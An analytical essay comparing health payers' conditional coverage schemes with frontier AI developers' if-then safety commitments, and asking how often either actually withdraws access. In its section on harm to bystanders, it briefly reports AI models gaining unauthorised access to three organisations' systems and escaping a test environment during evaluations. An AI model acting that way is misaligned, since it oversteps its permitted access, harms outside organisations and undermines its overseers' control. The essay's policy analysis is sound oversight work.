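# Making conditional AI deployment commitments lead to withdrawal

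## What a conditional commitment is and why health payers offer a comparison

A conditional deployment commitment is a promise to limit, suspend or withdraw an AI system if a stated condition comes true or the system falls short of a stated requirement. Developers of the most capable AI systems began publishing such promises in 2023. Health payers, the public bodies and insurers that decide whether to pay for a treatment, have made similar promises for about twenty years. They pay for a promising treatment while researchers collect evidence about it, and say they will stop if the treatment works less well than hoped.

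England's National Health Service (NHS) pays for etranacogene dezaparvovec, a gene therapy, for people with the more severe forms of haemophilia B, an inherited bleeding disorder. It does so while evidence on the therapy is still being collected, which can take five years at most. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then decides whether to recommend the therapy for routine use.

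In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4. It had not determined whether the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction well enough to need stricter protections than earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company applied the stricter protections as a precaution and planned to continue testing after release.

### The six parts of a commitment

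The condition is what must be true for the promise-maker to act, and the trigger is the finding, event or date that meets it. For the gene therapy, the condition is that the drug proves a poor use of NHS money. The evidence is the information that will show whether the condition holds, and somebody has to collect it by a deadline. The judge reads the evidence and decides whether the condition has been met. The default is whether access continues or lapses if nobody decides or the evidence is inconclusive. The action is the step that follows a trigger, which may be full withdrawal or only a restriction, such as limiting a system to fewer users. The penalty is what the promise-maker suffers for ignoring its own trigger.

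The Claude Opus 4 announcement specifies only some of these parts. The condition was a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, the evidence came largely from the company's own testing, and the company judged whether the model had reached the threshold. By default, access continued under the stricter protections. The only action Anthropic tied to the result of further testing was that it might remove or adjust those protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The announcement specifies no penalty and no finding that would lead Anthropic to withdraw the model, although Anthropic's wider policy did contain conditions for halting deployment.

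### How payers buy time for evidence

Two authorities control patients' access to a new medicine. A regulator decides whether a company may sell it. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency licenses only medicines it has assessed as safe. A payer then decides whether to fund the medicine, usually after a health technology assessment (HTA), a formal review of whether a treatment or device works and is worth its cost. NICE carries out these assessments for England, and the NHS has a legal duty to fund what NICE recommends (McPhail and Bubela, 2023, *Should Canada adopt managed access agreements in Canada for expensive drugs?*).

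Assessors commonly express a treatment's value as its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year at half health counts as half a QALY. A drug that costs £40,000 more than existing care and gives a patient two more QALYs therefore costs £20,000 per additional QALY, which the payer can compare with a maximum cost per QALY.

The method works badly when the evidence is thin, and McPhail and Bubela describe regulators authorising more drugs on immature evidence. The payer then has to choose between funding a treatment that may not work and withholding one that does. A managed entry agreement, also called a managed access agreement, is a contract between payer and manufacturer that is meant to avoid this choice. Some of these contracts are purely financial, such as a discount or a cap on total spending. Others depend on patient outcomes or new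 research. Coverage with evidence development (CED) is one of these, in which the payer temporarily funds a treatment on condition that someone collects further evidence about it.

Only a CED-type agreement can lead to withdrawal in the sense meant here. A discount settles the price without resolving the doubt about the treatment, and it requires no later finding. Payers still like discounts. *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe* (Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found European countries moving towards financial deals because agreements tied to performance are complex and burdensome. When the team interviewed 25 decision-makers in 2019, seven countries had CED programmes covering medical devices, with a total of 78 schemes.

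CED has two designs. Under "only in research", only patients enrolled in the study get the treatment. Under "only with research", all eligible patients get it while researchers study some of them. For devices, England, the Netherlands and Belgium mainly used "only in research", Spain and Switzerland mainly used "only with research", and Germany used the first for outpatients and the second for inpatients. The design largely determines how many people a later withdrawal would affect. It probably also affects the evidence, because patients who can get the treatment anyway have less reason to join a trial that might assign them to something else.

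AI has a loose parallel to "only in research". In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Both approaches limit how many people are exposed, but selected early users of a model need not be part of any study designed to answer a question.

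Payers also use CED when a refusal to fund a treatment proves unpopular. In Canada, the public reacted with hostility to a decision not to fund enzyme replacement for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. In 2005 the manufacturers, Genzyme and Shire, entered a CED agreement, and the study that followed later supported permanent funding. The agreement produced useful evidence, but it was also a way out of a political difficulty, and ending it with a second refusal would have been awkward.

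### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky explained the AI version of the idea to general readers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He had helped develop it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A developer that makes an if-then commitment agrees that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. If necessary, the developer will delay deployment, or development itself, until they are.

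In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if", which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

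Conditional commitments appeal partly because people who disagree can sign the same text. Those who expect the capability soon foresee real safeguards, while those who expect it late or never foresee little beyond some testing. Canada's Fabry agreement appealed for the same reason, since advocates and sceptics of the treatment could both wait for the study. The weakness in both cases is that the disagreement returns once the result is in, and by then one side has users or patients to defend.

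Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, that regulation would have to follow, and that the framework suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He now works on the design of Anthropic's policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

Developers publish their if-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities of their most advanced models to required safeguards or limits on deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024; December 2025 version) counts twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them state conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development. Halting plans to deploy a model is a smaller step than withdrawing one, because the model has no users yet.

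*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone writing conditions in 2020 might have named deceptive behaviour by a model as grounds for a pause. It says that models have since behaved that way or come close, and concludes that companies should pause now. The argument depends on a guess about what people would have written in 2020, but it does show the importance of writing a condition down early, before the behaviour has become familiar.

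### The two fields side by side

| Part | Health payers (CED) | AI developers (frontier safety frameworks) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The treatment does too little good for its cost; most European device schemes fixed no level in advance | A model reaches a dangerous capability before the required safeguards are ready |
| Evidence | Trials, patient registries and routine hospital data, often over several years | Tests of capability and attempts to break the safeguards, before and after release |
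| Judge | The payer or its HTA body | Usually the developer |
| Default | A date for reassessment, the review of the new evidence; coverage may run on if the data are poor | Before release, the model waits; after release, access continues until the developer acts |
| Action | Stop paying, or pay for fewer patients | Delay release, add safeguards, restrict users, halt development |
| Penalty | Rare; France may cut the price of a device if the data are poor | Mainly reputation; California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish |

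The Dutch device schemes came closest to filling in every row. At the start, all parties signed a covenant that set how effective the device had to prove to be. It also included an exit plan for ending access if the device failed or the data were too poor to support a decision.

In most rows of the table, the payer is better placed to stop than the developer. It usually judges somebody else's product, it saves money by refusing, and its agreement sets a date for revisiting the decision. Yet coverage continued in 22 of the 24 device schemes for which Federici and colleagues had a final decision. Officials in countries with such programmes rated writing a decision rule in advance and withdrawing a device that does not work as the hardest of thirteen tasks, though only three people scored the first and six the second, so the ranking is suggestive at best. If payers with these advantages seldom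 stop, there is reason to doubt that developers without them will. But developers have some advantages that payers lack, and the inference fails where those apply.

#### Who judges

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework, and that release required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold. That November, Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. It is good that this condition has a date, but the company itself judges whether its progress is sufficient.

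A developer that judges its own model loses revenue if it rules against it, so deciding to withdraw is harder for a developer than for a health payer. Carrying out the decision is easier, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access without anyone's consent, whereas a manufacturer turned down by NICE can appeal to a panel and then go to the High Court. Payers are also less independent than they look, because in France, the Netherlands and Switzerland the applicant for a device scheme, often the manufacturer, is responsible for the study the payer will rely on.

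Developers do sometimes decide against their own interests. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But that decision, like Google's restriction and Anthropic's delay, came before general release. The health equivalent is declining to cover a new treatment, which payers do far more readily than they end existing coverage. These three cases are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do with a model that people had come to depend on.

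Governments may take over some of the judging. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers design their own risk practices but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

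#### Benefit and danger

A payer can focus mostly on whether a treatment has a proven benefit because a regulator has already dealt with safety. An AI pledge depends mostly on whether the developer has contained a danger, so the developer does part of a regulator's work as well as a payer's.

This changes what a null result means. If a trial finds no effect, the treatment has not justified its price, but if a test for danger finds nothing, the model has passed. Developers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon with a model's help, so they set easier tasks and reason that a model that fails those would fail the real thing. If the model succeeds at the easier tasks, the results neither rule out danger nor prove it, and what happens next depends on the default. Claude Opus 4 was in roughly that position at its release.

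Developers are trying to take on more of the burden. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes working towards safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats rigorous ones as an aspiration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already sets out its reasoning claim by claim. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This format is an improvement because outsiders can challenge the claims. But support for "very unlikely" can weaken gradually, without any single result that obliges the company to act. On balance, the focus on danger makes withdrawal harder, except after a visible accident, which would put more pressure on a developer than a disappointing trial puts on a payer.

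#### Harm to bystanders

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Ending public access would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during testing, but they show that people can be put at risk by a model they don't use.

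A drug's risks and hoped-for benefits fall mainly on the same patients, who often want to keep it. Users of an AI system may get all of its benefits while non-users bear some of the harm, so users have even less reason to ask for its removal. This makes withdrawal harder when the developer answers mainly to its customers. Withdrawal is easier if non-users can go to a court or regulator with power to act, because non-users lose little when access ends.

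Competition adds a difficulty that payers hardly face. A payer's refusal applies across its whole health system, but when a developer withdraws a model, its rivals' models stay on sale. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky accepts that early commitments may contain an escape clause that releases a developer if a competitor outside the commitments is close to building something more capable. The clause is understandable, but it gives a developer that is reluctant to withdraw a model another reason not to.

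#### The pace of replacement

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, is dated 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eleven weeks later, on 17 November. NICE allows up to five years for collecting data, which is about two dozen times as long. Drugs stay in use for years, so a study begun at launch can still inform a decision about the same product.

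Fast replacement of AI models makes it easier to end access to any one model, since users expect to move on and usually have something to move to. But it makes it harder to withdraw a model because of the evidence. By the time the findings arrive, the developer may have retired the model for ordinary commercial reasons, and can say the findings do not apply to its successor. Payers for medical devices face a milder version of this, because manufacturers modify devices during a study. Officials with CED programmes rated it among their smallest problems, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

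AI developers also revise their promises quickly. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) describes as voluntary, had three new versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A condition may therefore change before anyone finishes gathering evidence on it.

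## How often health payers withdrew conditional coverage

Health payers have seldom ended conditional coverage because a treatment's results were disappointing. Researchers who counted the outcomes of programmes in the Netherlands, the United States and England, and of medical device schemes across Europe, found that coverage usually continued. When it ended, it was often for reasons other than the results of the studies the payer had asked for.

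### Removal advice in the Netherlands

In 2005, Dutch patients' access to trastuzumab, a new and expensive drug for early breast cancer, depended heavily on where they lived. After a public outcry, the health ministry asked for a scheme that would pay hospitals for costly new drugs while manufacturers studied them in everyday use. The scheme admitted drugs from 2006 to 2012. To qualify, a drug had to be likely to cost more than €2.5 million a year, have a proven advantage over existing treatments, and come with a plan to study whether doctors were giving it to the right patients and whether it was worth its price. After four years, the National Health Care Institute, the Dutch HTA body, was to reassess the drug and advise whether to keep paying for it.

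In *Implementing managed entry agreements in practice* (2019), Makady, van Veelen and colleagues traced the drugs through the institute's reports and notices up to May 2017. Two of them extracted the data independently. Makady and one co-author worked at the institute, which makes their unflattering findings about it easier to believe.

The institute started with 49 nominated drugs and dropped 24 after the first assessment. It moved two of those to a separate scheme for rare diseases. The others were likely to cost less than the minimum or had lost their expected advantage, for instance because an equally good drug had appeared. Of the 25 drugs it kept, it had fully reassessed 12. Five reassessments were in progress and eight were still waiting, in some cases because the first data were inadequate and the institute had allowed more time. The 12 completed reassessments took almost six years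 on average, and only one finished within the planned four.

The institute advised the government to keep paying for 10 of the 12 drugs, six of them with extra conditions. It advised the government to stop paying for the other two: eculizumab, for a rare blood disorder, and ranibizumab, for a form of the eye disease macular degeneration. When the journal accepted the article in September 2018, both recommendations to stop paying were more than five years old and neither had taken effect. The institute could only advise, and as far as Makady and colleagues knew, its guidelines had never specified who should act on the advice or how.

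Unfavourable evidence also came in for more drugs than the two that were removed. The institute called in a second committee when the evidence might justify a negative verdict, and it did so for seven of the 12 drugs. Four drugs for rare diseases had data good enough to show that they cost more than €80,000 per QALY, the threshold the institute applied. One was eculizumab. The other three, for Pompe and Fabry disease, stayed in the package with conditions.

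The institute found other ways to avoid recommending removal. For the asthma drug omalizumab, the second committee proposed that the manufacturer refund hospitals according to patients' results, with the stated aim of keeping the drug in the package. For natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, the institute postponed its decision until a separate expert round table reported. Seven drugs had evidence that might have counted against them, but the institute had decided against recommending removal for most of them by the time it wrote its final advice. It advised removing two, and the government removed neither.

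### Coverage that ended for other reasons

In 2019 the Netherlands started a programme that provides "only in research" coverage for rare-disease drugs and for drugs that European regulators authorised on incomplete evidence. Before the programme pays for a drug, the manufacturer, doctors, patients' organisation and authorities all sign an agreement that includes an exit plan. *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025) describes what had happened by April 2025 to the six medicines that had joined or were about to.

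- Entrectinib and larotrectinib, two cancer drugs, moved to regular funding after 22 months. They came in by a special route because the institute did not yet have a method for assessing drugs that target a genetic change wherever in the body the tumour is.
- Teduglutide was the only medicine still receiving conditional coverage.
- Atidarsagene autotemcel, a gene therapy for an inherited metabolic disorder, had not started. The parties were still negotiating its price and the terms of the agreement.
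- A manufactured form of human parathyroid hormone left the programme after its maker stopped producing it in 2024. Patients switched to another treatment.
- Ataluren, for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, left after losing its European marketing authorisation.

Ataluren is the clearest case in these programmes of access ending because of poor results. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency gave four negative opinions on it because the evidence the agency had requested showed too little effect. After the first opinion, the Dutch programme took no new patients but let existing patients continue, because the results for the subgroup it was studying were still disputed. The European authorities ended the authorisation in March 2025, and the Dutch programme stopped treatment for everyone in April.

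The evidence therefore led to withdrawal, even for people already taking the drug, but the regulator made the decision. Once the drug lost its authorisation, the payer had little left to decide. None of the four medicines that took the programme's regular route has reached reassessment, so nobody yet knows whether the Dutch authorities would act on a negative verdict of their own, although the signed exit plans make this more likely than it was in 2013.

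Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has also ended conditional coverage in ways that only look like withdrawal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can make national coverage decisions. When it doesn't, regional contractors decide what Medicare pays for in their area. Medicare's decisions to provide coverage with evidence development (CED) are all national.

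Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, searched CMS's website, trial registers, published literature and correspondence with the agency for every such decision from 2005 to 2022, and found 27. In four cases, CMS judged the evidence adequate and lifted the data requirement but kept the national coverage: neck artery stents, implantable defibrillators, MRI scans for people with implanted heart devices, and blood-derived products for chronic wounds. CMS revoked the national decision in two cases. The other 21 decisions were still in force with their data requirements, the longest after 16 years.

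One revocation concerned home oxygen for cluster headaches, a condition that causes attacks of severe pain. Medicare agreed in 2011 to cover the oxygen only within studies, but nobody set one up, so patients had essentially no coverage. No company expected to earn much from the oxygen, and studies would have been hard to run in people's homes. After ten years CMS accepted that no study was coming and revoked the decision, which left contractors free to pay for the oxygen and, if anything, made it easier to get.

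The other case concerned artificial hearts, which had six studies with published results. After 13 years the manufacturer asked CMS to reconsider, and CMS revoked the national decision as "no longer necessary or appropriate". As in the first case, coverage decisions passed to the contractors. Both times, CMS withdrew a national rule that had restricted payment to research. It did not find that either treatment had failed, and it did not forbid payment for either.

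In October 2023, CMS ended another national decision the same way, this one on amyloid PET scans, which detect deposits in the brain linked to Alzheimer's disease. For ten years, Medicare had paid for only one scan per patient, and only in clinical trials. According to Citeline's *CMS Expects 'Consistent' Coverage Of Amyloid PET Scans Even Without National Standard*, new drugs that remove the deposits had made the scans more important. CMS lifted the restrictions and let its contractors set coverage policy. None of the three revocations was based on a finding that the treatment or test did not work.

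The number of successes is less certain. CMS's guidance document *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024) also counts 27 decisions, but it reports that only three topics had been freed of the study requirement and kept national coverage, one fewer than Zeitler and colleagues found. CMS had approved more than 120 studies, 42 of which had produced evidence.

CMS may have dropped another requirement in 2026. Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Invites Comments on Proposed Decision Memo for TAVR* (2026) reports that in June CMS proposed ending the requirement for transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), which replaces a heart valve through a catheter, for patients with symptoms. CMS also proposed covering patients without symptoms, but only within studies. The decision was final by September, when three medical societies responded by stressing the importance of registries, according to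 the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). If the final terms match the proposal, conditional coverage of TAVR has ended for patients with symptoms and begun for those without.

Medicare has meanwhile added treatments to CED. It began covering replacement of the heart's tricuspid valve in March 2025, according to CCOK Advantage's *National Coverage Determination*, and an implanted device that stimulates a failing heart in October, according to Select Health's *National Coverage Determinations*. CMS's *Important Links* page lists 27 CED topics, but it includes amyloid PET, so it isn't a count of programmes still running.

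CMS uses the same term for success and failure. Its web page *Coverage with Evidence Development* describes a cycle as complete once the agency has reconsidered its decision and removed the study requirement. That definition covers both an approval and a revocation that follows ten years without a single study.

### How often coverage continued

Of the 24 coverage schemes for European medical devices reported by Federici and colleagues, at most two ended in withdrawal. In the other 22, the payer either confirmed coverage or extended conditional coverage because the data were too poor to support a decision. An extension continues access to a device that the scheme has not shown to work.

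The researchers had no final decision for the remaining 54 of the 78 schemes, many of which were still running. Their information came largely from interviews with officials, who might not have remembered or volunteered every failure. But every official reported little or no experience of a scheme that ended in a negative decision, which is consistent with the count.

England's Cancer Drugs Fund, a CED programme since July 2016, provides a larger sample. Several groups have counted the results of NICE's reassessments over different periods.

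NHS England's *Impact of the Cancer Drugs Fund (CDF) in Improving Cancer Survival* (2022) reports that 53 indications (uses of a drug for a particular disease or group of patients) had received this conditional funding by late 2022. Of the 26 that had left the Fund, 22 (85 per cent) had gained routine NHS funding. *NICE Cancer Drug Fund Exits* (Vidisheva, van Hees and Thurgar, 2024) counted 33 exits up to 20 June 2024, of which 29 (88 per cent) ended in a recommendation. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa) found that NICE had recommended 23 of 24 drugs it reviewed from February 2022 to March 2025. In *Cancer*, a written answer to Parliament, a health minister, Merron (2026), put the share at 96 per cent.

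These counts overlap, so adding them would count many drugs twice. Refusals were rare in all of them, and the later figures suggest that they became rarer. NHS England's figures imply four refusals among the first 26 exits, and Vidisheva and colleagues still found four among 33. If both counted in the same way, NICE recommended all seven treatments that left between the two counts.

In two of those four refusals, the company had made no submission to NICE. Those treatments failed to gain routine funding because nobody argued for them, which is how a commitment that lapses by default would work. The Dutch scheme had no such mechanism, and its overdue drugs remained covered. The minister's 96 per cent refers to medicines that NICE had re-appraised. It may leave out drugs whose makers never submitted a case, which would explain part of the gap between her figure and the earlier ones.

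NICE restricted drugs more often than it refused them. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that NICE recommended 23 drugs, five of them for narrower uses than under conditional coverage and one for a broader use. A count of full withdrawals omits those five restrictions, although each ended coverage for a group of future patients.

Merron explained that even when NICE turns down a medicine after the conditional period, existing patients can continue to receive it, while the NHS stops routinely funding it for new ones. The drugs in Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa's sample had spent a median of 43.6 months in the Fund. A refusal after that long can leave many patients on a drug that NICE has decided not to recommend.

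### Removals under budget pressure

The Cancer Drugs Fund withdrew drugs much more readily before it became a CED programme. The government set up the fund in 2010 to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected on cost-effectiveness grounds or had not yet recommended. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* puts its spending at £200 million in 2011/12 and more than £400 million in 2014/15. The later *Scoping Review of International Experience of a Dedicated Fund* describes it as far over budget.

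In 2015 NHS England removed 16 drugs from the Cancer Drugs Fund at once, four times as many as the reformed Fund later turned down in its first eight years. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Drug Cull By NHS Sparks Demands For NICE Reform* reports that NHS England cited clinical and cost-effectiveness. The drug industry's trade association expressed dismay, and the decision prompted new calls to scrap the Fund.

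Nobody has published a withdrawal rate for the old Fund that can be compared with the later figures. When NHS England removed drugs, it was not keeping a promise tied to a particular study. The Fund gained what NHS England calls clear entry and exit criteria only with the 2016 reform, after official reviewers had judged it unsustainable. Still, the episode makes it hard to argue that a health system can't take drugs away from cancer patients. NHS England did so when the bill had become too large to ignore, and it probably applied its tests of value as strictly as it did because the money was running out.

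The reformed Fund is under less pressure to drop any single doubtful drug, because keeping it adds little to the total bill. An AI developer earns money from a model that stays on sale, so the equivalent of the overspent budget would have to be a cost that grows the longer the developer leaves an unsafe model available, such as a fine or liability for harm.

### Why a low rate proves little

Low withdrawal rates don't by themselves show that payers break their promises, because a payer that always keeps its promise will also withdraw few treatments if most of those it admits are good.

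Suppose a payer conditionally covers 100 treatments, of which 80 are worth covering and 20 are not. The studies it orders correctly fail 12 of the bad treatments (60 per cent) and wrongly fail 4 of the good ones (5 per cent). If the payer acts on every negative result, it withdraws 16 treatments and keeps 84, including 8 bad ones. A payer can therefore keep its promise to withdraw treatments that fail and still continue coverage 84 per cent of the time.

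The expected withdrawal rate depends heavily on how many of the treatments are good. If 95 of the 100 are good, the same studies lead to about eight withdrawals. If only 60 are good, the studies produce 27 negative results. A payer that ignores 11 of those results makes 16 withdrawals, the same number as the faithful payer in the first example, so an outsider who sees only the number of withdrawals cannot tell the two payers apart.

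Small samples make the problem worse. If 16 per cent of reviews go against the treatment and the payer always acts on those reviews, 24 reviews will still produce two or fewer withdrawals roughly one time in four. The European device figures are therefore compatible with payers that always act. The English total of four refusals in 33 is even more compatible, since such a payer would refuse four or fewer about 37 per cent of the time.

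Some evidence suggests that the real programmes admitted mostly good treatments. The first Dutch scheme accepted only drugs with a proven advantage over existing ones. In England, Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that the health gains companies submitted at the end of the conditional period were broadly similar to those submitted at the start. If the Fund had admitted many failures, the estimates would probably have fallen. But the companies produced both sets of figures, which is a reason for some caution.

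Manufacturers also choose whether to take part. Since 2019 the Dutch institute has invited the makers of four eligible drugs to apply to its new programme, without success. One company said that collecting data on Dutch patients was not worth the time and money. A company that privately doubts its drug has another reason to stay away, though nobody has shown that any company did so for this reason.

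The other explanation for a low rate is that the studies miss failures. In *Does participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund resolve uncertainty*, Okediji, Austin and colleagues examined a random sample of 12 topics from the Fund and found that 47 per cent of the uncertainties named at entry remained unresolved at reassessment. Most of that team work at NICE, and the results are preliminary. If they hold up, a committee approved some of the Fund's drugs more because it was willing to accept uncertainty than because the results were clear.

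A payer can also get better value without withdrawing coverage, because a company that expects a refusal may lower its price enough to make the drug acceptable. NHS England describes a similar case with osimertinib, a lung cancer drug. NICE at first refused it as an initial treatment for advanced disease, and the company then renegotiated and gained access on terms that NHS England considered better value. A credible threat of refusal would have the same effect, but it would not appear in a count of refusals. AI developers have less room for such bargains, because a lower price does not make a dangerous model safer.

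### What followed a negative finding

A better measure of whether a payer keeps its promises is how often it acts when the evidence goes against a treatment. This measure depends much less on the share of treatments that are good. In the example above, the faithful payer acts on 16 of 16 negative results, and the less faithful one acts on 16 of 27.

By this measure, the first Dutch scheme looks quite different. The institute advised removing two of 12 drugs, or 17 per cent, which is almost exactly the rate expected from the constructed example, so its advice was about as strict as one could expect. But the government removed neither drug, so the rate that mattered to patients and taxpayers was zero. These cases are good evidence that a sound review can leave access unchanged, but because there are only two, they are weak evidence about Dutch payers in general.

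| Programme | Cases with an outcome | Negative findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospital drugs, 2006 to 2012 (Makady and colleagues) | 12 of 25 | 2 | Neither drug removed by September 2018 |
| Dutch programme since 2019 (Versteeg and colleagues) | 4 of 6 | 1, by the European regulator | New patients stopped at once, all patients 19 months later |
| US Medicare, 2005 to 2023 (Zeitler and colleagues; Citeline) | 4 freed of data requirements, 3 national decisions revoked | None behind the revocations | Contractors free to pay |
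| European devices (Federici and colleagues) | 24 of 78 | At most 2 led to withdrawal; others unknown | Coverage confirmed or extended in 22 |
| Cancer Drugs Fund, 2016 to June 2024 (Vidisheva and colleagues) | 33 | 2, plus 2 cases with no company submission | No routine funding for new patients |

Among the payers that made their own decisions, England had the best record of withdrawing coverage. When NICE did not recommend a drug, the rule was that routine funding stopped for new patients, and no ministry had to be persuaded separately. In the Netherlands, one body made the finding and another made the decision, with no agreed process for acting on the finding. These arrangements probably explain the difference in follow-through more than any difference in resolve, but two refusals in each country are too few to be sure.

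Payers can avoid negative findings as well as ignore them, which weakens this measure. The Dutch institute gave conditional advice on drugs whose evidence might have justified removal, and European device payers extended schemes with poor data. Neither these decisions nor unfinished reviews count as negative findings, and the unfinished reviews may include a disproportionate share of the failures. At least some of the 13 outstanding Dutch drugs were late because their data were inadequate, so the 12 whose reviews were finished were probably the better-studied ones.

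Outsiders could see the gap between advice and action in the Netherlands because the institute published its advice and someone else controlled payment. When one organisation collects the results, interprets them and decides what to do, it can respond to an unfavourable result by requesting more testing before any outsider hears of it. Most AI developers do all three themselves. To judge whether a developer keeps its commitments, an outsider would need to see a list of the models it withdrew and its dated test results, including those that led to no action.

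## What frontier AI developers promised and what they did when conditions came due

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 not to build or release AI systems whose dangers they could not control. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025.

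Each company agreed to publish a framework stating which severe risks it would consider intolerable. In extreme cases, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risk below a set threshold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist then leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models.

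The pledge makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. But it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, so a company can stay within the pledge by changing them. The pledge also doesn't mention withdrawal. Continuing to serve a model arguably counts as deploying it, in which case a company would have to stop once the risk passed the threshold, but the signatories did not say so explicitly.

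### What the frameworks require

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in its current form on 8 July 2026, the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It lists four developments that call for stronger safeguards:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
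- a model can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind;
- people rely so heavily on AI systems that the systems could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage;
- AI can automate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot commit to following its recommendations unilaterally.

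Anthropic's duty to delay covers only models that reach the threshold for automating AI research, and depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

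This leaves out what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic has no duty to delay then, or when it can't tell what its competitors are doing, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to know. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that doesn't oblige it to.

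OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development. It had not yet worked out what those should be, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

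If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI must therefore keep its requirements if it is unsure what competitors have done, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay under the same uncertainty. On paper this makes OpenAI's clause stricter, although OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions.

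Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses thresholds called critical capability levels. Under its September 2025 framework, it can release a model that reaches one of these levels only after its internal governance bodies consider the model's safety case adequate. Some models that could accelerate AI research also need a safety case before large-scale internal use. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is looser than either of the other clauses, because it doesn't specify what others would have to do or how far Google could relax its safeguards in response.

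| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duty | Model reaches the threshold for automating AI research | Model reaches High or Critical capability | Model reaches a critical capability level |
| Required action | Delay, in two competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until safeguards are specified | Adequate safety case before release |
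| Who decides | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
| Models already in use | Regular risk reports | Review of safeguards that seem to be failing | Updates to the safety case |
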